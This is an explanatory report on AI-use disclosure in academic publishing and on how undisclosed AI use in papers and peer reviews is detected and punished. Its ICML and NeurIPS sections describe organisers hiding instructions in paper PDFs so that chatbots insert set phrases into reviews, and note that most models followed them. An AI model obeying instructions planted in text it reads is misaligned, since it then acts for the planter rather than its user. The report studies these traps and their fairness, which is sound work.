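From a full-text collection of 164,579 papers, He and Bu searched the 75,172 published since the start of 2023 for statements about AI help with writing. After using an AI model to remove papers that merely studied AI, they found 76 disclosures, a rate of 0.1%.

More than half of the 75,172 papers date from 2023, when many authors had never used a chatbot and many journals had not yet written a rule. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later. The later figure is more informative, but the sample contains only 4,513 papers from 2025, so 0.43% represents at most about 19 disclosures.

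Two thirds of the papers with disclosures came from journals with an AI policy. About 70% of all the journals had one, so this is roughly what we would expect if policies made no difference to disclosure. A proper comparison would use the share of all sampled papers that came from journals with a policy, which may differ from 70%.

He and Bu may also have missed some disclosures. They report counting those in the methods and acknowledgements sections, but Elsevier asks for a separate section. Their search pattern for such sections matches headings in which "AI" comes before "declaration", "statement" or "disclosure", but Elsevier's recommended heading begins "Declaration of generative AI". Unless another part of the search found these sections, the count could be too low for Elsevier, one of the world's largest publishers. Disclosures made only in a cover letter or submission form would not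 appear in the published text.

### What the 40-to-1 ratio means

In early 2025, about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it, according to a calculation by He and Bu. They divided the estimated share of AI text, which the result implies was about 17%, by the 0.43% of papers with a disclosure.

This compares a share of text with a share of papers. The 17% estimate applies to the text of the whole collection and doesn't show how many papers contain AI text. The table shows three ways the same amount of AI text could be spread over 10,000 papers, assuming that all the papers are the same length and that 43 disclose AI use.

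| How the AI text is spread | Papers that used AI | Papers that used AI for each disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote all of 1,700 papers and none of the others | 1,700 | 40 |
| AI wrote 34% of the text in half the papers | 5,000 | 116 |
| AI wrote 17% of the text in every paper | 10,000 | 233 |

The ratio of 40 is correct only in the first row, which is the least realistic. Most authors who use AI probably don't use it to write the whole paper, so more papers are likely to contain undisclosed AI text than He and Bu suggest.

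However, the ratio can also exaggerate how many authors broke a rule. The estimate can't distinguish text that a chatbot drafted from text that it polished, and some journals don't require authors to disclose polishing. If only a tenth of the 5,000 papers in the second row had used AI in a way that required disclosure, 500 papers should have included a disclosure, or about 12 for each one that did. Some of the journals also had no disclosure rule. The ratio is therefore good evidence that readers rarely learn about AI use, but it doesn't measure compliance.

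### Medical journals that ask at submission

Since 2023, the JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, has required every author submitting a paper and every peer reviewer to answer questions about AI. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues studied the answers at 13 of these journals in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) reports that only 3.3% of authors disclosed any AI use, and that 68% of the disclosures were for correcting or refining language.

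The BMJ Group in Britain had a similar result. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) found that 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals disclosed AI use. In earlier surveys, between 28% and 76% of researchers reported using it. If those percentages applied to these manuscripts and every use required disclosure, between one in five and one in thirteen authors who used AI disclosed it.

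The true rate of compliance could be higher, because someone who says in a survey that they use AI may not have used it for the paper in question, or may have used it only to find articles to read. The same problem affects the comparison between lawyers' AI use and declarations in Canada's Federal Court. But most of these authors could have complied only if AI use were far rarer than even the lowest survey figure.

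*Author AI Disclosure*, a reposted letter by the JAMA study's researchers, reports that disclosure rose over time to as much as 6%. The researchers suspect that authors disagree about which uses they should disclose. Peer reviewers disclosed AI use even less often than authors. JAMA advises reviewers not to put confidential manuscripts into AI models, so reviewers may have disclosed little because they followed this advice or because they didn't want to admit ignoring it.

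### Computer science and mathematics

Computer scientists disclose AI use far more often. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosures in 40% of the 3,216 papers accepted by EMNLP 2025, a language technology conference, and in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Mohapatra and Pruthi used an AI model to find the disclosures, after checking that its results matched people's on a sample of 100.

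About 96.5% of the ICLR disclosures mentioned help with editing, so very few can have been statements that no AI was used. At least 62% of all ICLR submissions therefore disclosed some AI use. Even if every author had used AI, most disclosed at least some of that use.

The same disclosure statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions that had no authors in common. According to it, a chatbot was used only to improve the language, not for the ideas or experiments. AI detection software flagged the statement as AI-generated. Mohapatra and Pruthi worry that such disclosures are "performative", written to satisfy a policy rather than to inform anyone.

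The repetition alone is weak evidence of that, because many authors do use chatbots only for language and publishers encourage standard wording. Elsevier supplies a sentence with blanks for the tool and the reason. It is more worrying if authors let a chatbot write the denial without checking that it was true of their paper.

Mathematicians have recently started disclosing AI use at similar rates, and the use they disclose often goes beyond editing. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) spent one week in September 2026 opening every new paper in two fields on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before a journal has accepted it.

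| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 56% |
| AI helped with the mathematics | 53 | 35% |
| AI helped only with language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5% |
| No AI used | 6 | 4% |

Of the 152 papers De Bie covered, 40% disclosed some AI use. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). Disclosure may have risen during the autumn, but De Bie covered only two fields, so some of the difference may come from the choice of papers.

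De Bie emailed every paper's authors to ask for a statement or, if the paper already had one, to thank them and suggest improvements. Several of the 33 replies came from authors who promised to add a statement when they revised the paper. Some authors refused to name the model they had used. De Bie thinks the true share of papers with AI mathematics is probably higher than a third. This seems likely, because more than half of the papers had no statement and only six ruled AI out.

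### Why do some authors disclose more than others?

The venues differ in whether anyone asked the authors, when they wrote the papers, and what their field considers normal.

| Papers | How authors were asked | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| He and Bu, early 2025 | Usually through the journal's written policy | 0.43% |
| JAMA Network, from 2023 | A compulsory question for every author | 3.3% overall, later up to 6% |
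| BMJ Group, 2024 | Disclosure at submission | 5.7% |
| EMNLP 2025, accepted | In the paper or on a submission checklist | 40% |
| ICLR 2026, submitted | Encouragement to add a section to the paper | 64% |
| Mathematics preprints, September 2026 | No general requirement | 40% |

Asking authors directly whether they used AI probably increases disclosure. The two medical groups recorded disclosure rates roughly ten times higher than He and Bu found in published papers, though the journals differ and a form also captures disclosures that don't appear in the published paper. Asking is clearly not enough by itself, since JAMA asked everyone and still had a rate far below ICLR's. It isn't necessary either, because the mathematicians disclosed AI use before De Bie wrote to them.

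The threat of punishment explains even less of the difference in disclosure rates. Mohapatra and Pruthi describe the two conferences' policies as lacking strict enforcement, yet authors disclosed AI use much more often there than in medicine, where ICMJE treats hiding it as possible misconduct. But that warning may be too recent to have affected the medical figures. ICMJE (2026) expanded its AI guidance and revised its section on misconduct in January 2026, after authors had submitted the BMJ manuscripts.

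Timing also matters, because the medical data are older than the mathematics data and disclosure was rising in every series that covers more than one date. But EMNLP took place in the same year as the latest papers in He and Bu's data, and its disclosure rate was almost a hundred times theirs. Differences in AI use are also too small to explain this gap. Even if every EMNLP author used AI and only 28% of medical authors did, AI use would be less than four times as common at EMNLP.

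That leaves the habits of each field as the most likely explanation. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite earlier research that found people in quantitative and experimental fields more open to using AI and disclosing it. The experiments on reputation described earlier also suggest that admitting AI use harms a person's reputation less among people who use it for the same work. A computer scientist who has read dozens of papers with an AI section may find it odd to omit one and worry less about editors' reactions than a cardiologist who has never seen one.

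"Habits" is partly a label for whatever the other explanations don't account for, though, and nobody has tested it directly. Springer has told the editors of a journal on whose board De Bie serves that it will require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026, which may soon provide a better test. If disclosure then rises faster in Springer's mathematics journals than in journals whose rules stay the same, the requirement is probably the reason.

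A compulsory statement would also make it easier to tell why a paper discloses no AI use. The 85 mathematics papers without a statement include work by people who used no AI, people who thought their use too minor to mention and people who hid it. If everyone had to answer, an author who used AI would have to disclose it or lie. For a similar reason, De Bie recommends that authors who used no AI say so in the paper.

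### What do researchers want to know?

Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary it is to disclose AI use for each of 21 research tasks, from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always necessary). The average rating was 2.95, but individual opinions varied widely.

Respondents cared most about AI uses that shaped the research and least about those that polished the paper, but authors mostly disclose the latter. Creating artificial data sets scored 4.02 and proposing new hypotheses 3.54, while finding relevant literature scored 2.46 and suggesting a title scored lowest.

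| Task | How necessary disclosure is (1 to 5) | Share of ICLR disclosures that mention it | Share of EMNLP disclosures that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating artificial data sets | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Writing or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing a paper for readability | Below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

This doesn't prove that authors are hiding the important uses. Far more people ask a chatbot to fix their sentences than to create a data set, so editing would be the most commonly disclosed use even if everyone were honest. Machine learning papers built on artificial data also often explain in the methods section how the authors made the data, without repeating it in the AI statement. To find out whether authors leave out important uses, researchers would need to know how those authors used AI, for instance from saved chatbot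 logs.

The disclosures also differ from what readers want. Of the respondents, 71% expected authors to take responsibility for the AI-assisted work, but only 23% of ICLR disclosures and 2% of EMNLP disclosures contained such a statement. Nearly half of the ICLR disclosures listed tasks that AI had not done, which respondents considered the least necessary detail.

Fewer than half of respondents wanted the name of the model, although COPE and Elsevier require the name of the tool. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that the main commercial models seem roughly equivalent to readers. De Bie wants more detail from mathematicians, including the model and the theorem or lemma it helped with. This difference makes sense because a reader of a proof may want to check the AI's part closely, while the choice of chatbot hardly matters if it only corrected punctuation.

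### Rules for each task

Mohapatra and Pruthi propose replacing broad rules about "any use of AI" with a list of tasks. They base this on their review of 65 leading computer science conferences, 35 of which had a disclosure policy, mostly borrowed from four professional societies. Two of the societies required disclosure of any AI use but gave little guidance on when or where to disclose it, and none of the four specified what details to include. STM (2025), a publishers' association, similarly warned that publishers' guidelines had not kept up with the tools and left authors unsure what to declare.

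Under the proposal, disclosure would depend on a task's average score in the survey:

- Mandatory for scores of 3.5 or more: creating artificial data sets, developing theories and proposing hypotheses.
- Recommended for scores from 2.5 to just under 3.5: 13 tasks, including designing experiments, writing code, translating and drafting parts of the paper.
- Optional for scores below 2.5: editing for readability, finding literature, formatting references, and suggesting a structure, title or keywords.

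The list would help an author who doesn't know whether to disclose a grammar check. It would also make statements shorter and more useful, because papers with only light editing would not need one. Springer Nature has instead decided to have authors declare copy editing. This spares them from judging where editing ends and rewriting begins, but readers will have to look for the important disclosures among thousands about grammar.

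The cut-offs are fragile, however. Proposing hypotheses falls in the mandatory group by only 0.04 points in a survey of 109 volunteers from one discipline, and a different sample could easily have moved it to the recommended group. Merely recommending disclosure when a chatbot drafts part of a paper also seems too lenient, since many people have that use in mind when they ask whether AI wrote a paper. Mohapatra and Pruthi encourage conferences to repeat the survey among their own researchers before setting rules.

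A list of tasks also leaves out how much the human did. The respondents rated each task three times: with no mention of human involvement, with close supervision of the AI, and with loose supervision. On average, loose supervision raised the score by 0.49 and close supervision lowered it by 0.44. If those shifts apply to code, its average of 2.96 corresponds to about 2.5 (on the border of optional) for a programmer who checks every line and about 3.4 (close to mandatory) for one who accepts whatever the chatbot writes.

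Rules that considered how closely authors supervised the AI would match readers' views better, but authors would have to judge their own diligence, and few would call their checking loose. It would be simpler to have authors describe the checks they made, such as two authors testing the code, as Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend in their template.

Some medical journals vary their rules by task. *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (RheumNow, 2026) summarises JAMA's August 2026 guidance: authors must not use AI to generate references, should not use it to generate opinion pieces or letters to the editor, and must specifically disclose permitted uses in the acknowledgements. In *On AI Disclosures* (2026), Kretschmer, a computer scientist in Texas, calls for all journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed disclosure. The essay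 opens with an example that lists each use of a chatbot, even recalling words from their definitions.

Detailed rules can expose authors to bias. Authors who disclose that AI translated their paper also reveal that they are probably not native English speakers, and a reviewer may hold that against them. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding disclosures of language help from reviewers until the review is over. This seems sensible for editing. It is riskier for translation, because a mistake could change the meaning, and a reviewer who knew that AI had translated the paper might be best placed to notice it.

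A good form can help authors write a more complete disclosure. In *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026) had 31 academic authors describe their AI use, first on their own and then using a form with questions about each stage of the work. The statements written with the form were more complete and on average 127 characters longer, and participants felt no less comfortable with them. All the participants had agreed to write a disclosure, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who would rather not disclose their AI use would do so if given a form.

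Even authors who are willing to disclose their AI use may not remember what the AI did. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had worked with a chatbot often couldn't tell a week later which ideas and sentences were their own. A research paper can take a year, so Elsevier recommends that authors record their AI use as they go, for example by saving their prompts and the chatbot's answers. It also expects them to be able to produce documentation if an editor asks.

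## How is undisclosed AI use in publishing detected and punished?

Editors and conference organisers mostly catch undisclosed AI use when an author or reviewer has been careless. The signs include leftover chatbot phrases, references to papers that don't exist, and text that detection software flags as AI-generated. Machine learning conferences rejected hundreds of submissions over AI use in 2026, while journals have corrected or retracted very few published papers.

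### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Evidence | About one paper or review | About a large body of them |
|---|---|---|
| A leftover chatbot phrase | Someone pasted in a chatbot's output, but not how much | A minimum, because light proofreading removes the phrase |
| A fabricated reference | Nobody checked it; AI is a likely source but not the only one | A trend over time |
| A high score from a detector | AI text is probable; not what AI did or whether it broke a rule | A fair estimate, if the error rates are known |
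| An admission | AI use, and its purpose if the account is honest | Little, because people who admit it may not be typical |

Early versions of ChatGPT had a button labelled "Regenerate response", and some authors accidentally copied the label into their papers along with the chatbot's answer. In one paper in the journal PLOS ONE, the phrase was in the reference list. That prompted a check of all 76 references, and 18 of them appeared not to exist. Without the leftover phrase, the false references might never have been found. The journal retracted the paper in 2024.

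An audit led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, *Fabricated citations* (2026), checked 97.1 million references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. AI probably caused most of this tenfold rise. But the audit can't show that AI invented a particular reference, since an author may have copied it from another paper. A fabricated reference also doesn't prove that the author hid anything, because the paper may disclose the use of AI.

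Publishers sometimes wrongly blame AI. Sage retracted a 2022 paper full of "tortured phrases", odd substitutes for standard scientific terms, and attributed them to a language model. The paper had appeared months before ChatGPT was released. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who tracks such papers, could reproduce the phrases with Spinbot, a tool that rewords text, but not with language models. Sage then corrected its retraction notice, according to Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer*.

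Reviewers are not much help in detecting AI use when a paper contains no obvious sign of it. ENTtoday (2025) summarises a study in which most of the reviewers could not tell that GPT-4o had written an entire manuscript.

### How often is a detector's flag wrong?

How reliable a detector's flag is depends partly on how common AI text is among the manuscripts being checked. Suppose a publisher checks 10,000 manuscripts with a detector that catches 90% of those that contain AI text and wrongly flags 1% of those that people wrote.

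| | If 20% contain AI text | If 2% contain AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts with AI text | 2,000 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,800 | 180 |
| Manuscripts without AI text | 8,000 | 9,800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 98 |
| All flags | 1,880 | 278 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 4% | 35% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns. Its flags are less reliable when AI text is rare, because there are few AI-written manuscripts to flag correctly and many more human-written ones to flag by mistake. As AI use spreads, a flag becomes more reliable, but the number of wrongly accused authors hardly falls.

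These errors matter much less when estimating how many manuscripts in the whole collection contain AI text. An analyst who knows both error rates can take the 1,880 flags, subtract the 100 expected if people had written everything, and divide by 0.89, the flag rate for manuscripts with AI text minus the rate for those without it. The result is 2,000, the correct number, though the analyst still can't tell which manuscripts they are.

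Real detectors can be more accurate than the one in the example. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale tested detection software on text submitted to 10 journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), where they both work. To measure false flags, they used text from 2021 to September 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The software flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts (0.22%), 13 of 18,303 methods sections (0.07%) and 4 of 12,908 peer reviews (0.03%). With an error rate of 0.22%, about 11% of the flags in the right-hand column of the table would be wrong, instead of 35%. However, scientists may since have adopted some of the words that chatbots often use, which would make their own writing harder to distinguish from AI text.

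### Writers whose first language is not English

Detectors may wrongly flag some authors more often than others. An early detector wrongly flagged non-native English speakers, and He and Bu say their method may also mistake such writers' style for AI. *Disclosure is not documentation*, a 2026 review of how researchers record their AI use, cites work that advises against using detectors as the only basis for a misconduct decision, because they may be biased and their accuracy is limited.

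The cancer journals' data suggest that newer software wrongly flags non-native English speakers less often. Evanko and Di Natale do not report which countries the 40 wrongly flagged abstracts came from. But even if all 40 came from non-English-speaking countries, and those countries had produced only half of the abstracts submitted, their false-flag rate would have been about 0.4%. This evidence is indirect because an author's country is a rough guide to their first language. A better test would run current detectors on recent papers that non-native speakers are known to have written without AI.

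Correct flags can also lead to unfair treatment. The AACR's software could not distinguish AI-written text from text that AI had translated or edited, and it flagged authors at institutions in English-speaking countries less than half as often as others. A researcher in Osaka who writes an abstract in Japanese, translates it with AI and says so has followed the rules, but an editor who looked only at the detector's score couldn't tell that abstract from one a chatbot made up.

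### Detected and disclosed use at the cancer journals

In 2024, AI-detection software found AI text in 23% of abstracts, 10% of methods sections and 4.8% of peer reviews submitted to the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). The association requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit, but fewer than 25% did so (Price, 2025, *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*).

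It is unclear whether that figure is a share of all authors or only of those who had used AI. If it covers only AI users, more than three quarters of them broke the rule. If it covers all authors, compliance could have been much higher, because the software found AI text in only 23% of abstracts. The figure more likely covers only AI users, since Price presents it as a failure to follow the rule. To find out, the publisher would need to compare each flagged manuscript with its disclosure.

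The AACR also banned peer reviewers from using AI in late 2023. In that quarter, the number of reviews with detected AI text fell from 46 to 34. Evanko and Di Natale call this a drop of more than 50%, but these counts give a drop of 26%, so the percentage or one of the counts must be wrong. If the counts are right and the number of reviews stayed the same, chance alone would produce a change at least that large about one time in five.

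Detections soon began rising again after the ban. The 348 reviews flagged in 2024 average 87 per quarter, almost twice the number just before the ban. The ban may still have slowed the growth, but there is no comparison group of journals without a ban to test this. It also made previously allowed AI use unauthorised, which gave reviewers more reason to hide it.

Reviewers rarely disclose that they used AI. At the JAMA Network, 0.7% reported using it between July 2023 and March 2025, according to Science Editor (2025). The AACR's detection rate for 2024 was about seven times as high, though it covers different journals.

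### Few published papers are corrected

In their audit, Topaz and his team flagged 2,810 papers for fabricated references. He told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that 98.4% of them remained uncorrected, so journals had acted on only about 45. Corrections take months, and some of the papers were recent, but many dated from 2023 or 2024.

Journals have been almost as slow to act on leftover chatbot phrases, which are much easier to confirm. Researchers collected publications with such signs of undeclared AI use, and journals had acted on only 15 of the first 500 or so. They retracted six, formally corrected five and silently altered five (one paper was both formally corrected and silently altered). Four of the five formally corrected papers still breached the publisher's disclosure policy, for example because the journal deleted the chatbot's words without adding a statement that the authors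 had used AI.

A stealth correction changes a published paper without telling readers. It can help conceal AI use, because deleting a phrase such as "Regenerate response" may remove the only visible evidence. *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2026) lists 163 papers with stealth corrections of every kind, 32 of them new. Most of the new cases had nothing to do with AI. In 16 of them, for instance, the publisher MDPI moved articles out of special issues whose editors had co-written them. The true total is certainly higher, since a change is counted only if someone notices that two versions of a paper differ.

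There seems to be no reliable count of retractions for undisclosed AI use. Saqr's *Dissecting AI-related Paper Retraction Across Countries and Institutions* analysed 3,974 retractions for "computer-aided" misconduct, a much broader category than undisclosed AI use. Even an obvious case can be hard to classify. *Radiology Case Reports* withdrew a paper in which a chatbot had identified itself as "an AI language model", but stated in its notice that AI use, though a breach of the journal's policy, was not the reason.

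Alex Glynn, one of Aquarius's co-authors, told Bradford, a writer for The Scientist, that publishers should more promptly retract papers with clear AI misuse. Glynn did not think that He and Bu's findings made a case for detection software. Starting with the clear cases makes sense because anyone can verify a leftover phrase or a missing reference without trusting a detector.

### AI-written reviews at ICLR and ICML

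ICML and ICLR are large machine learning conferences where researchers review one another's papers. In 2026, their organisers dealt with AI-written reviews very differently.

The 2026 ICLR conference allowed AI but required authors and reviewers to disclose any use. The detection company Pangram Labs estimated that chatbots had written 21% of the conference's 75,800 reviews entirely, or about 16,000, as Naddaf reported in Nature. According to *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process*, the conference ran two detectors and told area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, which reviews both detectors had classified as entirely AI-generated. The chairs could treat this as one sign of a poor review. Reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor reviews would lose their place in future years, but ICLR has not said how many it removed or how many of those had used AI.

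The organisers looked for fabricated references to detect undisclosed AI use in submitted papers. In November 2025, ICLR had announced that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use, but only where an area chair found concrete evidence such as false claims or invented references. Software then checked each paper's references against databases and the web. The software made many mistakes, such as flagging real papers whose non-English titles the authors had translated, so at least three people examined each case and authors could appeal.

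ICLR rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions without a full review (desk rejection). That total covers every kind of violation, including fabricated references, which have no separate figure. In practice, the penalty was mainly for not checking references, much as it is in court. An author who hid extensive AI use would probably have escaped by checking every reference, but disclosing AI use would not have prevented rejection for a false one.

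ICML punished the use of AI itself. It offered reviewers two policies, one that banned AI and one that allowed it for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Only reviewers who chose the ban or said they would accept either policy had to work without AI. ICML's *LLM Policy* warned that reviewers who broke the rules could have their own papers rejected.

The organisers then hid an instruction in every paper's PDF for chatbots to include two particular phrases in their reviews. A chatbot would read the instruction, but people would not see it. The software chose the phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). A review containing both phrases was almost certain to have come from a chatbot, and a person also checked every case.

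| ICML outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Reviews found to break the AI ban | 795, about 1% of all reviews |
| Reviewers who wrote them | 506 |
| Reviewers whose own submissions ICML rejected | 398 |
| Papers rejected as a result | 497, about 2% of submissions |
| Reviewers caught in more than half of their reviews, and removed | 51 |

The organisers have corrected these figures. They first linked all 506 reviewers to the 497 rejected papers, but 108 of the reviewers had no current submission for which they were the designated reviewer. The 1% understates how often people broke the ban, because the total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI.

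Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of any false accusation at one in 10,000. If ICML had instead run all its reviews through an ordinary detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human text, it would have got roughly 800 false flags, about as many as the hidden instructions caught in total. But the method can miss people who used AI. Most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in tests, but a reviewer could avoid detection by removing the instruction or rewriting the chatbot's answer. The organisers acknowledge that they may have caught only "the most egregious and careless uses".

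The penalty also affected people who had done nothing wrong, because every co-author lost the paper if its designated reviewer used AI. A reviewer with no paper at stake lost only the reviews and perhaps a place in the reviewer pool. Some reviewers wrote to accept responsibility, and the organisers thanked them but did not announce a reduced penalty.

NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, adopted hidden instructions for its 2026 reviews. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* describes the objections. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, said that a trap which "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship between reviewers and organisers. He had at first rejected one paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction to manipulate AI reviewers, but he withdrew that judgement after finding the same instruction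 in a second paper. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, said researchers there had shown "overwhelming support". ICML's trap is easier to defend because its reviewers had agreed to the ban.

### Rejection by detector at NeurIPS

The NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, relied most on detection software. Its rules required people to write the papers, with AI limited to copy-editing or similar changes, and authors had to state how they had used it. In *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, NeurIPS explains that Pangram's software divided each paper into passages of about 100 words and flagged those that were probably AI-generated. A paper's score was the share of its passages that were flagged.

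| Score | Other evidence | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected, normally without appeal |
| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers, at least one scoring this high, or another rejected paper | 79 | Rejected, normally without appeal |
| 50% or more | The author denied using AI or declared nothing | 22 | Rejected, normally without appeal |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors proved they had followed the rules |

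The first three groups add up to 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions. To check for false flags, the organisers ran the software on 159 papers from a 2022 conference held before ChatGPT's release, and none scored 50% or higher. But a sample of this size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 2%, or roughly 18 wrongly flagged papers among the 969 submissions. Pangram's internal and external audits put the rate below 0.1%, or at most about one paper.

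The organisers also tested the software on passages that a chatbot had proofread or lightly edited. It flagged none of them, but the test used only ten original texts. Their thresholds also let some AI-written papers through, as three of ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT scored below 90%.

One rejected author objected that the detector was uncalibrated, according to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*. That author ran it on papers by the track's chairs and got scores between 24% and 69%, all below the 80% threshold. But a paper scoring 69% would have been rejected if its authors had said they used no AI, so the objection is strongest against the rule for the 22 papers.

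### Does detection punish the right people?

Critics can fairly object that enforcement by detection punishes people who are careless or falsely flagged and misses those who carefully conceal their AI use. A reviewer who rewrites a chatbot's review in their own words breaks ICML's ban as much as one who pastes it in. Once authors know how AI text is detected, they may also spend their time disguising it instead of checking whether it is true.

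The carelessness is often worth punishing in itself, though. Someone who pastes in a review without noticing two strange phrases probably hasn't read it closely, and an author who cites nonexistent sources has misled readers whether or not they used AI. Penalties for these failures can be fair even if they catch only a minority of people who hide AI use.

Penalties are harder to justify when the only evidence against someone is a high AI-detection score. The position-paper track asked authors who were allowed to appeal to provide drafts from before and after the AI edits, and an analysis showing that AI had added no new substance. An author who had followed the rules but kept no drafts might be unable to do this.

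The rule for the 22 papers gave AI users a reason to be honest, because a score between 50% and 80% led to rejection only if the author had denied using AI or declared nothing. But if the software wrongly gave such a score to a paper written without AI, the author's truthful denial led to rejection, normally without appeal, while a false admission of light copy-editing could have saved the paper.
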